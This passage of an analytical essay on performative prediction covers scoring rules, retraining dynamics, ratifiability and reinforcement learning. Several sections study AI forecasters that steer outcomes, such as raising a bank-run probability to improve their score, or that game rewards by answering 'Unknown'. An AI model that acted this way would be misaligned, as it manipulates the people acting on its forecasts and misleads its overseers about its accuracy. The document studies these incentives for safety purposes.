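The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K = 50, a given small error lowers the newspaper's score about 4,200 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. Training on this rule would do little to teach a model the difference between 0.45 and 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues make the same point about paying a human expert, who might stand to gain millions of dollars for precision at some probabilities and a few cents at others. A designer who accepts errors of up to 0.05 for this newspaper can use K = 10, which reduces the ratio to about 5. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under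 any such rule, for a given limit on the slope of f, the unevenness of the stakes must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, under any proper scoring rule, however uneven its stakes, some reaction functions make the report with the best expected score inaccurate by at least a certain amount. This minimum is roughly proportional to the forecaster's influence when that influence is weak.

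Geometry helps explain the difference between two and three outcomes. Forecasts over three outcomes fill a triangle, and the expected score of a correct forecast can be drawn as a height above it, forming a bowl with a single lowest point. The forecaster would like the true probabilities to be higher up the side of the bowl. With two outcomes, the triangle shrinks to a line, so she can only misreport up or down the slope, which an exponential rule penalizes heavily. With three, she can also gain by misreporting sideways, along a contour line, if people react by moving the true probabilities uphill. The penalty for a sideways error depends on how sharply the contour bends, and her best sideways error is about as large as her influence multiplied by the radius of the bend. This error can't be small everywhere, because the contours surround a single lowest point and have to cover the whole triangle,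 so some of them must be wide.

### Calibrated forecasts with the highest loss

Self-consistency has its own drawback, which Perdomo describes in terms of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she assigns probability v happen a fraction v of the time. For example, it should rain on 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain. Multicalibration also requires this within various groups, such as winter days or coastal towns. Perdomo proves that a predictor that is multicalibrated on the outcomes it brings about is also performatively stable relative to the rival models that the multicalibration tests cover.

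If Bob repeatedly jumps with a credence of 0.5, he clears the chasm half the time, so he is exactly calibrated and meets the standard. But his expected loss is 0.25 per jump, the highest of any constant credence, whereas certainty would reduce it to zero.

Both can be true because calibration limits only the part of the Brier loss caused by forecast errors. The rest comes from the event's uncertainty, which is greatest at a probability of ½ and which Bob could remove by being certain.

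Perdomo's own construction shows the same thing in a case with no exact fixed point. The true probability is p + 0.01 if the announced p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The predictor tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.5 and announcing a number very slightly above it. The event happens 51 percent of the time after the first announcement and about 49 percent after the second, so the errors cancel. Once the two numbers are close enough together, no test that varies continuously with the forecast can detect the errors. The predictor's loss is about 0.25, almost exactly the worst possible here. Its loss would be 0.01 if it always announced 0 or always announced 1.

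Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should actively steer outcomes as well as match them. This goes too far if accuracy is the only goal. Announcing 0 and announcing 1 have the same loss here, as two of the newspaper's bank-run forecasts did, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer a forecast that leads a student to graduate over one that leads her to drop out. Perdomo mentions that a loss function can also reward desirable outcomes, and a school would need such a loss function if it wanted its forecasts to improve graduation rates. A calibrated predictor's high loss shows only that the future is uncertain, which people may prefer to a predictable disaster.

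### When the difference matters

If a forecast has little influence and concerns a single event, the choice between honesty and the lowest loss hardly matters. For a straight-line reaction function with a slope of 0.1, the best-scoring report is off by at most 0.05, and the event's true probability differs by less than 0.006 from its value at the fixed point. Many forecasters make larger errors for ordinary reasons, such as having too little data.

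When the forecaster has more influence, its error is no longer a good guide to the harm it does. Suppose the reaction function has a slope of 0.9 and a fixed point of 0.55. The forecaster gets the lowest Brier loss by announcing a probability of 1, which makes the true probability 0.955. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of only 0.045 and might call the forecaster nearly honest. But the forecaster has raised the probability of the event about 40 percentage points above the fixed point to improve its score. If the event is a bank run, depositors should worry much more about that increase than about the error.

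Emily's garden shows that even weak influence can matter if one forecast affects many other outcomes. Suppose her credence about the child in front of her changed each other child's chance of coming out to play by at most 0.01 instead of 0.5. If she were certain that child was there, each of the others would stay indoors with probability 0.01 and add 0.0099 to her expected loss. With 102 children in the summerhouse, her expected loss would be slightly more than 1, the loss from denying that the child in front of her was there, so denial would again give her a lower loss. A predictor scored on thousands of related questions could likewise lower its total loss by giving a completely false answer to one of them, even if that answer barely affected each of the others. To rule this out, a designer would have to limit the combined effect of each answer on everything else that counts towards the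 score.

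## Whether retraining and deliberation reach a ratifiable point

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous reaction function has a fixed point, but retraining may not find it. In the earlier example of a city in a drought, the true chance of dry taps was f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, so 0.5 was the only forecast that was correct once announced. If the city starts at 0.9 and refits every week, it announces 0.18, 0.756, 0.295, 0.664 and so on. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the last one and 80 percent as far away. The forecasts converge, but they take 17 weeks to get within 0.01 of 0.5, and De Lille gave residents about 13 weeks' notice of Day Zero.

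### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that myopic retraining converges to a unique stable model if ρ = Lβ/α is below 1. Here L measures how strongly the data respond to the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and α is the least curvature the loss has anywhere.

The ratio matters because it limits how far apart two models can be after refitting. Suppose engineers deploy two versions of a model whose parameters are a distance d apart, and refit each to the data it brings about. The two sets of data differ by at most Ld, measured by the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one set into the other. The slope of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in a data point, so at any given parameter value the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most βLd. At the lowest point of one curve, that curve's slope is zero,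 so the other curve's slope is at most βLd. The other curve's slope changes by at least α per unit of distance, so its lowest point is at most βLd/α away. These lowest points are the refitted models, which are therefore at most ρd apart.

If ρ is below 1, each refit brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that refitting leaves exactly one model unchanged, and that retraining approaches this model from any starting point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this result with Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a correct public forecast exists, which uses Brouwer's theorem. Banach's theorem requires the feedback to be weaker than Brouwer's does, but it also provides a method for finding the fixed point.

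For a single probability under the Brier loss, β and α are equal, so ρ is the largest absolute slope of f. It is 0.8 for the city and 0.5 for the newspaper whose readers respond by f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Convergence can be very slow when ρ is close to 1. Cutting an error to a thousandth of its size takes 10 refits if each one halves the error, but 688 refits, or more than 13 years of weekly refitting, if each one removes 1 percent.

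Often only some of the data respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theorem to such cases. If 40 percent of the data would be the same whatever the model predicted, ρ is 60 percent as large, and retraining can converge under feedback that would otherwise be too strong. But the unresponsive data may change for other reasons, such as the weather, and then the stable model changes too and retraining has to follow it.

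### What can go wrong when feedback is stronger

When ρ is 1 or more, retraining can diverge. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, predicting a number θ makes the outcome 1 + Lθ. If L is 2, the only stable prediction is −1. A forecaster who starts at 0 then predicts 1, 3, 7 and 15, while one who starts at −1.1 then predicts −1.2, −1.4 and −1.8. If L is 1, there is no stable prediction, and the forecast rises by 1 with each retraining.

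Retraining can still converge when ρ is above 1. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, the steepest slope of f is about 1.25, yet retraining reaches 0.1 or 0.9 from every starting point except 0.6. The newspaper loses only the guarantee that every starting point leads to the same forecast.

Retraining can fail to converge, however weak the feedback, if the loss is not curved. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome y is Lθ with L > 0, and the loss is θ times y. The only stable value is 0. If the engineers start at 0.01, y is slightly positive, so the loss is a sloped straight line in θ and is lowest at the endpoint −1. After they deploy −1, y is negative and the loss is lowest at 1. The model then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if L is tiny.

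This condition excludes some common methods. Farina and Perdomo point out that squared loss and log loss lack the required curvature in models with several parameters, unless engineers add a penalty for large parameter values. The penalty raises α and so lowers ρ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can eliminate the equilibria of interest. It can also make the stable forecast wrong. Suppose the newspaper with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to its Brier loss. Each refit then gives a forecast halfway between the true probability and ½. Retraining converges faster than before, but to a forecast of 0.533 when the true probability is 0.567.

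These failures are partly due to retraining itself. Anagnostides and colleagues give another algorithm that efficiently finds an approximately stable model when ρ is very slightly above 1. They also proved that with stronger feedback, finding one is hard in general for any method.

### Smaller steps

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by moving only part of the way towards the latest data. Suppose residents overreact to forecasts of dry taps, so that

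f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p,

cut off at 0 and 1. The only correct forecast is still 0.5. With the Brier loss, a step of gradient descent moves the forecast some fixed share of the way from p to f(p), so the share measures the size of the step.

| Share of the gap closed at each step | Forecasts after a first forecast of 0.6 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (full retraining) | 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625, 1, 0, 1 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |
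| 80% | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | Alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.475, 0.506, 0.498 | Converges to 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.575, 0.556, 0.542 | Converges slowly to 0.5 |

With full retraining, the city ends up alternating between announcing that the taps will certainly run dry and that they certainly won't, and it is wrong every time. The forecasts look like those for the bridge that jams unless the traffic service predicts a jam. Unlike in that case, a correct forecast exists, but the city overshoots it each time it retrains.

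If each step closes a share s of the gap, the remaining distance near a fixed point is multiplied by 1 − s(1 − f′) at each step, where f′ is the slope of f there. Full retraining (s = 1) therefore converges locally if f′ is between −1 and 1. Small enough steps converge whenever f′ is below 1, however steeply f slopes downward. Treutlein and Hudson prove this for smooth, strictly proper scoring rules, as long as the rule penalises small errors near the fixed point.

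Small steps can stop a city from overcorrecting in a drought, but they don't help when f slopes upward by more than 1. In the bank-run example, the slope near 0.6 is 1.225, so readers' reactions push the newspaper's forecast away from 0.6, and smaller steps only slow that movement.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved that ρ = 1 is also the exact threshold for gradient descent. Whenever ρ is 1 or more, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever step sizes are used. This is consistent with the table because ρ doesn't measure the direction of the feedback. A guarantee based on ρ alone has to cover runaway cases like 1 + 2θ as well as overreactions that small steps would correct.

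Refitting to all past data, not just the latest, has a similar effect to taking ever smaller steps. If the overreacting city announces the average of the true probabilities it has observed so far, its forecasts are 0.6, 0.35, 0.5375, 0.506 and 0.502.

Engineers can also update a model many times before they deploy it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying after each new observation with updating on many observations first. Both methods converge when ρ is below 1. In their experiments, deploying after each one generally worked better when feedback was weak, and waiting worked better when it was stronger. But if the overreacting city waited until it had updated almost all the way to the latest data before each announcement, it would be back to full retraining and would alternate between 0 and 1.

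### Deliberation in small steps

Philosophers have described deliberation as a similar process. Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* models an agent who starts out unsure what she will do. She works out which act looks best by her current beliefs and shifts some of her credence towards doing it. She then updates her beliefs about the world to reflect this new inclination, and repeats the process. Frank Arntzenius's 2008 article *No Regrets* defends a related theory, in which a rational agent's credences about her own acts end up in equilibrium. Joyce's advice to Paul about the button that kills psychopaths takes a similar approach.

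For the man deciding whether to flee Damascus, let x be his credence that he will stay. With the payoffs used earlier, staying looks better than leaving by 8 − 16x. Suppose he changes x by 0.05 times this advantage each time he reconsiders. Starting from 0.6, his credence falls to 0.52, then to 0.504, and settles at 0.5. If he instead changes x by 0.15625 times the advantage, his credence goes from 0.6 to 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625, 1, 0 and 1. These match the city's forecasts under full retraining, because both processes multiply the difference from 0.5 by −1.5 at each step and keep the result between 0 and 1.

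If the man is less patient, he might become certain at each stage that he will go to whichever city looks better. He then never settles, even if Death is a worse predictor. Suppose Death is right only 51 percent of the time. Staying is then better by 0.2 − 0.4x, so at x = 0.51 Aleppo looks better by 0.004, and the man switches to it completely. At x = 0 staying looks better, so he switches back. The expected value of a mixture of two cities is a weighted average, so it is linear in x, like the loss that made the retrained model alternate between −1 and 1. The Brier loss is curved, which is why a forecaster who refits completely can still converge when feedback is weak.

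Skyrms proved that if an agent becomes certain through deliberation that she will do A, and A was ratifiable throughout some final stretch of that deliberation, then A has the highest causal expected utility by her final beliefs. The proof assumes that her beliefs about how acts and states are connected change continuously as she deliberates, and that she reaches a decision. An act that was ratifiable when she started may stop being so as she deliberates, and Skyrms notes that a "myopic deliberator", who doesn't think ahead to the moment of choice, may never converge, even when a ratifiable act exists. If an agent has the foresight to see that no act is ratifiable, he thinks she may as well take the one that looks best now.

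A forecaster who converges to 0.5 can publish that number as a forecast, but the man still has to decide where to go after his credences settle at x = 0.5.

Deliberation and retraining also require different knowledge. Like Paul with his button, the man can reconsider as often as he likes without changing the facts, but he has to know how reliable Death's appointment book is. A city that retrains doesn't need to know f, because it can observe how people respond to each announcement, but residents experience every false alarm during retraining.

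An AI system could in principle replace some of its retraining with internal reasoning. Treutlein and Hudson note that the same procedure can describe either training an oracle on real outcomes or the internal reasoning of an oracle that has beliefs about how people will react. An oracle that understood the overreacting residents could find 0.5 privately and announce it straight away. But it might misjudge them. If the true reaction function were 1.25 − p, announcing 0.5 would make the true probability 0.75. The private search would not reveal this error, but a single public forecast could, if the city had enough data to measure the result.

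### What trial and error can converge to

Reinforcement learning also works by repeated steps in the world, with a system learning from rewards which actions to take. Bell and colleagues examined what such systems learn when their rewards depend on both the action they take and their policy, which is the probability they give to each action.

Bell and colleagues' motivating example is an autonomous car that can drive carefully or aggressively. If it picks a style at random each day, other drivers don't know which to expect, and careful driving may look best because it prevents enough accidents to outweigh the extra travel time. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite reports of real drivers bullying timid autonomous cars.

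Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a strongly ratifiable one, at least in the situations that the learner keeps encountering. They assumed that the learner eventually takes almost only actions with the highest estimates, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true values of the actions under that policy. If the learner converged to a policy that used a worse action, a better action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would switch to it.

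In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy. A learner that nearly always takes one box gets about 10 each time, but when it occasionally tries both boxes, it gets about 15. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty more often, and if the learner converges, it ends up with 5. The learner correctly estimates the value of each action under its current policy, but it doesn't estimate how much it would get under a different policy.

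In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the learner's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, which is to choose each move a third of the time. This policy is also ratifiable.

Bell and colleagues also proved that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards, and the chances of moving from one situation to another, depend continuously on the policy. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. As with forecasts, a learner may not reach such a policy even though it exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small and shrinking share of random exploration. It can't converge in this problem because it never mixes evenly.

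### A problem that repels the learner

That failure may be due to the crude way an ε-greedy learner chooses. Softmax learners are more flexible because the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. A parameter called the temperature controls how strongly they favour the action with the highest estimate. At a high temperature they choose all actions almost equally often, and as the temperature approaches zero they take the action with the highest estimate almost every time, unless the estimates are nearly equal.

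Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that softmax learners can fail too. It has three actions, and the expected reward of each has two parts:

- Action 1 earns the probability with which the learner takes action 2. In the same way, action 2 earns the probability of action 3, and action 3 that of action 1.
- If all three probabilities are at least ¼, each action also earns a bonus proportional to its own probability.

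The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time. If the learner instead takes the actions with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the exact formula gives expected rewards of about 2.05 for action 1, 1.94 for action 2 and 1.92 for action 3. The most common action looks best, so the learner takes it even more often and moves further from the even mixture. Once one of the probabilities falls below ¼, the bonus disappears and there is no ratifiable policy. Action 3 then looks best when the learner mostly takes action 1, action 2 when it mostly takes action 3, and action 1 when it mostly takes action 2.

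Bell and colleagues proved that a learner in this problem almost surely never converges if it keeps exploring, learns about all actions at the same rate and becomes ever more responsive to small differences in its estimates. Softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero can meet these conditions. The even mixture resembles the bank-run forecast of 0.6, except that the newspaper's forecast could move to either of two other fixed points, while this learner has no other fixed point.

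### Cooling too quickly

Bell and colleagues also ran experiments in which a softmax learner could converge. They changed Death in Damascus so that the reward for going to Aleppo when Death expected it was 5 instead of 0. The reward was still 0 for staying in Damascus when Death expected it, and 10 for being in either city when Death expected the other. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability a, the expected reward is 10 − 5a for Aleppo and 10a for Damascus. These are equal at a = 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time and otherwise stay in Damascus. This is also the best policy, with an expected reward of about 6.67.

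The learner's temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger cooling exponent c meant faster cooling. The experiment used 20,000 trials for each value of c, in multiples of 0.025. A run counted as having converged if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps, since a learner stuck in Aleppo would value it at about 5. The learner converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough, and the curve showing how often it converged had a distinct kink at c = 0.5. The kink remained in a check that used 510,000 trials for every multiple of 0.005 from 0.5 to 0.55.

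A plausible explanation is that random errors in an average of n rewards shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than this, the learner becomes increasingly sensitive to chance differences. It might then almost always go to Aleppo and rarely test whether Damascus has become better. The speed of cooling, like the size of a retraining step, can determine whether a learner reaches a ratifiable policy, even when one exists and is worth reaching.

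### When it may be better not to arrive

In another experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chose each move with the same probability as the learner. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The only ratifiable policy is again to choose each move a third of the time.

This policy is worth −3 per game, and no policy is worse. When the players choose differently, the learner is as likely to lose 10 as to win 1, and they choose differently most often when the policy is an even mixture. Always playing rock would be worth 0, because the opponent would always play rock too. But it isn't ratifiable, since paper would beat the opponent's rock.

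The learner tends to drift away from the even mixture. If it plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each, rock is worth −2.7, paper −2.6 and scissors −3.7. Paper is worth the most, but rock is close behind and well above scissors, so these values do little to correct the excess of rock. In Bell and colleagues' five plotted runs of a slowly cooling softmax learner, the policy didn't settle. They conjecture that such learners never converge in this game.

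They also asked whether a learner whose policy keeps changing can still take each action a steady share of the time. They proved that ε-greedy and similar learners can do this only if every action with a positive long-run share would be worth the same if the learner always took it. In the modified Death in Damascus, always going to Damascus is worth 0 and always going to Aleppo is worth 5, so an ε-greedy learner can't take the two in steady shares. In the rock-paper-scissors game, all three moves meet the condition because each is worth 0 if always played. But in five runs with 1 percent exploration, the learner favoured one move at a time for longer and longer phases, and the shares kept oscillating.

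For this learner, failing to converge may be better than converging. During a long phase of playing mostly rock, it would usually draw, so its average reward would be close to 0 instead of −3. Someone who checked only whether the policy had settled would rank the worse outcome higher.

### Other learning methods

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to future work. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of first estimating their values. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On average, it shifts probability towards actions that earn more under the current policy, without accounting for how the change in policy will affect the rewards. In the Newcomb problem above, taking both boxes earns 5 more under every policy, so REINFORCE drifts towards taking both, even though the average reward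 falls from 10 to 5. With small steps, it behaves much like Skyrms's deliberator. It would also tend to drift away from the even mixture in the rock-paper-scissors game with large penalties for losing.

The theorem about ratifiable policies also covers learners that estimate values with a neural network, provided the estimates become accurate once the policy settles. This condition is hard for a large network to meet, because correcting its estimate for one situation can change its estimates for others. If the estimates stay inaccurate, the network may settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable because it never learns that another action would have been better.

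## Which training signals reward steering

The same scoring rule can train a forecaster that steers or one that doesn't. Suppose again that when a newspaper forecasts a bank run with probability p, its readers' response makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The stable forecast is then 0.6, while a forecast of 1 has the lowest Brier loss. Training with the Brier loss can lead to either forecast, depending on whether the training procedure accounts for the forecast's effect on readers when it adjusts the forecast.

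### Two gradients of the same loss

Gradient descent calculates how small changes to a model's parameters would change the loss, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. To keep the algebra short, we treat the forecast p as the only parameter.

Suppose the newspaper announces p, waits to see whether a run happens, and then computes the gradient. By then the outcome y is a recorded 0 or 1, so the slope of the loss (p − y)² is 2(p − y). The average value of y is f(p), so the average slope is

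2(p − f(p)).

Gradient descent therefore moves the forecast towards f(p). Treating the outcome as a constant like this is a stop-gradient.

The newspaper could instead differentiate its expected loss, which is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². A change in p now changes the size of each possible loss and also how likely each one is, so the slope is

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The added term is the reward for steering. In it, 1 − 2p is how much more the newspaper loses if a run happens than if it doesn't, and f′(p) is how much a higher forecast raises the chance of a run.

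The two slopes can have opposite signs. If the newspaper announces 0.8, the true probability is 0.7. With a stop-gradient the slope is 0.2, so the newspaper lowers its forecast. But its loss is 0.04 if a run happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so making a run more likely would lower its expected loss. The full gradient includes this effect, which adds −0.3 and makes the slope −0.1, so the newspaper raises its forecast. If it keeps updating, it reaches 0.6 with the stop-gradient and 1 with the full gradient.

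For other smooth proper scoring rules, the slope of the expected score (where higher is better) is g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p). As before, g(p) is the reward for pushing the probability up. A stop-gradient removes the g(p)f′(p) term.

Engineers usually get a stop-gradient by default, because training software differentiates only the calculations in the program, and the newspaper's readers aren't part of the program. To get the full gradient, engineers have to add a model of the readers or compare the results of different forecasts.

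*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) added such a model. Small neural networks predicted what would happen after each of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose an action. The training gradient included the effect of the predictions on that choice. The networks became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards actions with predictable results, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply. The decision-maker's payoff stopped improving at about the same time. When Hudson further trained networks that had already learned to steer, without the part of the gradient that ran through the choice, they steered less.

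### How common procedures compare

Most training procedures don't calculate either formula explicitly, but one can sort them by what they compare:

| Training procedure | What it compares | Forecast it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning on past data | Forecasts of events the model couldn't affect | The true probability of those events |
| Gradient steps on the outcomes of published forecasts | Slightly different forecasts, on the same outcome | Stable |
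| Policy gradients, one forecast per event | Forecasts, each on the outcome it brought about | Optimal |
| Policy gradients, several forecasts per event | Different forecasts, on the same outcome | Stable, or close to it |
| Value estimates for whole forecasts | Forecasts, each on the outcomes it brought about | Optimal |
| Choosing models by their loss after deployment | Models, each on the data it brought about | The best-scoring candidate |

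When a model trains on past data, its forecast has no effect on the outcome, so f′ is zero and the two gradients are the same. Training on this data neither rewards nor discourages steering.

Gradient steps on the outcomes of published forecasts follow the stop-gradient on average, as Treutlein and Hudson point out. This is still true if the newspaper averages over a batch of outcomes. Whether the forecasts converge depends on the slope of f and the step size, but if they do, they converge to a fixed point.

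With policy gradients, the model draws forecasts at random and learns to repeat those that scored well. If the newspaper publishes 0.6 on some days and 1 on others, its average loss is 0.24 when it publishes 0.6 and 0.20 when it publishes 1, so it learns to publish 1. It doesn't need information about its readers, because the scores already include the effect of their reactions.

Policy gradients reward steering only if the outcome depends on the forecast the model draws. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model draws an answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. The expected policy gradient is then exactly half of a gradient step on the Brier loss, provided the right answer doesn't depend on which answer the model draws. On questions with settled answers, policy gradients therefore don't reward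 steering any more than supervised learning does.

Suppose instead that the newspaper draws both 0.6 and 1 each day, publishes one of them at random, and scores both against the outcome. When it publishes 0.6, the forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24 and the forecast of 1 has a loss of 0.40. When it publishes 1, both have a loss of 0.20. Comparing the two forecasts within each day now favours 0.6, because publishing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable also lowers the other forecast's loss.

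A learner can also keep a running estimate of the score each forecast gets and announce the forecast with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson note that these estimates converge to each forecast's expected score on the outcomes it produces, so the learner ends up with the optimal forecast. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. The newspaper's readers respond to the forecast itself, so the learner can discover a forecast's effect by trying it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the learner's policy, and the learner can't discover this response by trying a different action. If the forecaster sealed her forecast in an envelope and a predictor had already arranged the bank's affairs to match her policy, a value-based learner could settle only on 0.6.

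Choosing among finished models is an easily overlooked form of training. Engineers often save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. They also compare models trained with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step. This selection rewards steering if they deploy each candidate and compare the losses that follow, even if they trained every candidate with a stop-gradient. Comparing the candidates on stored data doesn't reward steering. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, warn about selecting checkpoints by deploying them, and propose a "consequence-invariant" training process that forbids it. Hudson adds that economic competition could have the same effect, since forecasters with better track records would win customers.

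This pressure grows with the number of forecasts. The expected loss is only 0.04 lower for a model that always announces 1 than for one that announces 0.6, and individual losses vary widely. The newspaper would need about 420 forecasts from each model to bring the standard error of the comparison down to half the true difference. A newspaper that forecasts bank runs will never have that many, but a video platform could collect them in seconds. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) also notes that outer loops of selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

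### An outer loop that revealed a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally that adding an outer loop can change what a learner does, even if the loss stays the same. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if a learner doesn't respond to it.

In the supervised test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now but reduces the error later.

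Krueger and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues expected the learners to defect because they were trained to maximize only the current reward.

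With ordinary training, the learners almost never pursued the delayed benefit in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent and makes random changes to every learner's hyperparameters. With large populations, learners often gave up present performance for future performance. They did so more when the population was larger or the intervals were shorter.

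When selection works over a longer period than the learners do, it can reward investments that they ignore. This can't be the whole explanation for their cooperation, because they also cooperated when selection took place after every step and used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that they did so because cooperation is correlated across steps. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so its current reward is probably higher. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though cooperating at any step lowers the reward for that step.

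That is how an evidential decision theorist would justify cooperating with someone who thinks like her. Cooperation can arise even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tested a simple value-based learner that considered only its current reward and explored 10 percent of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, with defecting after defection, which gives −0.5.

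As a remedy, they moved the learners between copies of the environment at each step, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, except with small populations and very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20 percent in one case. But the remedy didn't work well in their third and most realistic experiment, a simulated news site.

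On that site, showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below.

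Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that the site's users would change under any recommender. The experiment shows that selection can increase this change, but it can't show how much this happens on real sites. The two simpler tests are better evidence about the cause, because the learners had the same loss and the same opportunities with and without the outer loop.

### Language models trained to forecast

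Engineers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast real events, often with the Brier score as the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on live questions. The agents search for information, give a probability, and receive their reward once the question resolves. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question, all scored on the same outcome. Even if people acted on one of the forecasts, this comparison would mostly reward accuracy, as it did when the newspaper scored two forecasts a day.

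Other designs could reward influence more. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents to maximize the sum of their scores over a series of forecast dates. If people could see and react to the forecasts, an early forecast that made later outcomes easier to predict would raise this sum. *AlphaBet* also tests a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score. Both are strictly proper, but neither would remove the incentive to make such forecasts.

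No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether language models trained in these ways learn to steer, or what they do when offered a self-fulfilling answer. *FutureWorld* reports that its agents' forecasts improved over successive days of training, but this doesn't settle either question.

The nearest evidence comes from a model that couldn't change the outcomes but could choose which answer to be scored on. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model answered open-ended questions and stated its confidence in each answer. When the reward was the Brier score alone, about 40 percent of its answers were "Unknown", with a confidence close to zero. Because "Unknown" is almost certain to be wrong, that confidence was almost perfectly accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share to about 4 percent. This result shows that training on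 a proper score can favour easy predictions over useful ones.

Extreme forecasts aren't enough to show that a model is steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100 percent, which can happen even if nobody reads them. A better test would use simulated readers with a known reaction function f(p), which gives the event's probability after they read a forecast of p. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, a model that learned to announce 0.6 would be forecasting accurately, since f(0.6) = 0.6, while a model that moved to 1 and stayed there would probably be steering.

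*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* adapts the prisoner's dilemma test of Krueger and colleagues to language models. Commenters on the post discuss how the results are hard to interpret, because a model might cooperate only by imitating people in its training data who cooperated. One suggestion is to run the test in an invented language, where imitation would help less.

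### What past data leave open

Developers could avoid rewarding steering by training only on past events. But Hudson and Treutlein argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) that this doesn't determine what the model will do once people act on its forecasts. Past data contain no cases in which the model's forecast affected the outcome, so models that would behave very differently in such cases can fit the data equally well.

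Suppose a bank run has probability 0.4 when nobody publishes a forecast, and the newspaper trains its model on an archive from that time. Three models might all predict 0.4 for the archived events and have the same loss. When the newspaper starts publishing their forecasts, they could behave as follows:

- One predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. It still announces 0.4, and the true probability becomes 0.5.
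- Another looks for a forecast that will match its beliefs after publication, and announces 0.6.
- The last looks for the forecast with the lowest expected loss, and announces 1.

Testing the models on new events would help to tell them apart, but only if people saw the forecasts and reacted to them. More data from the archive would not help.

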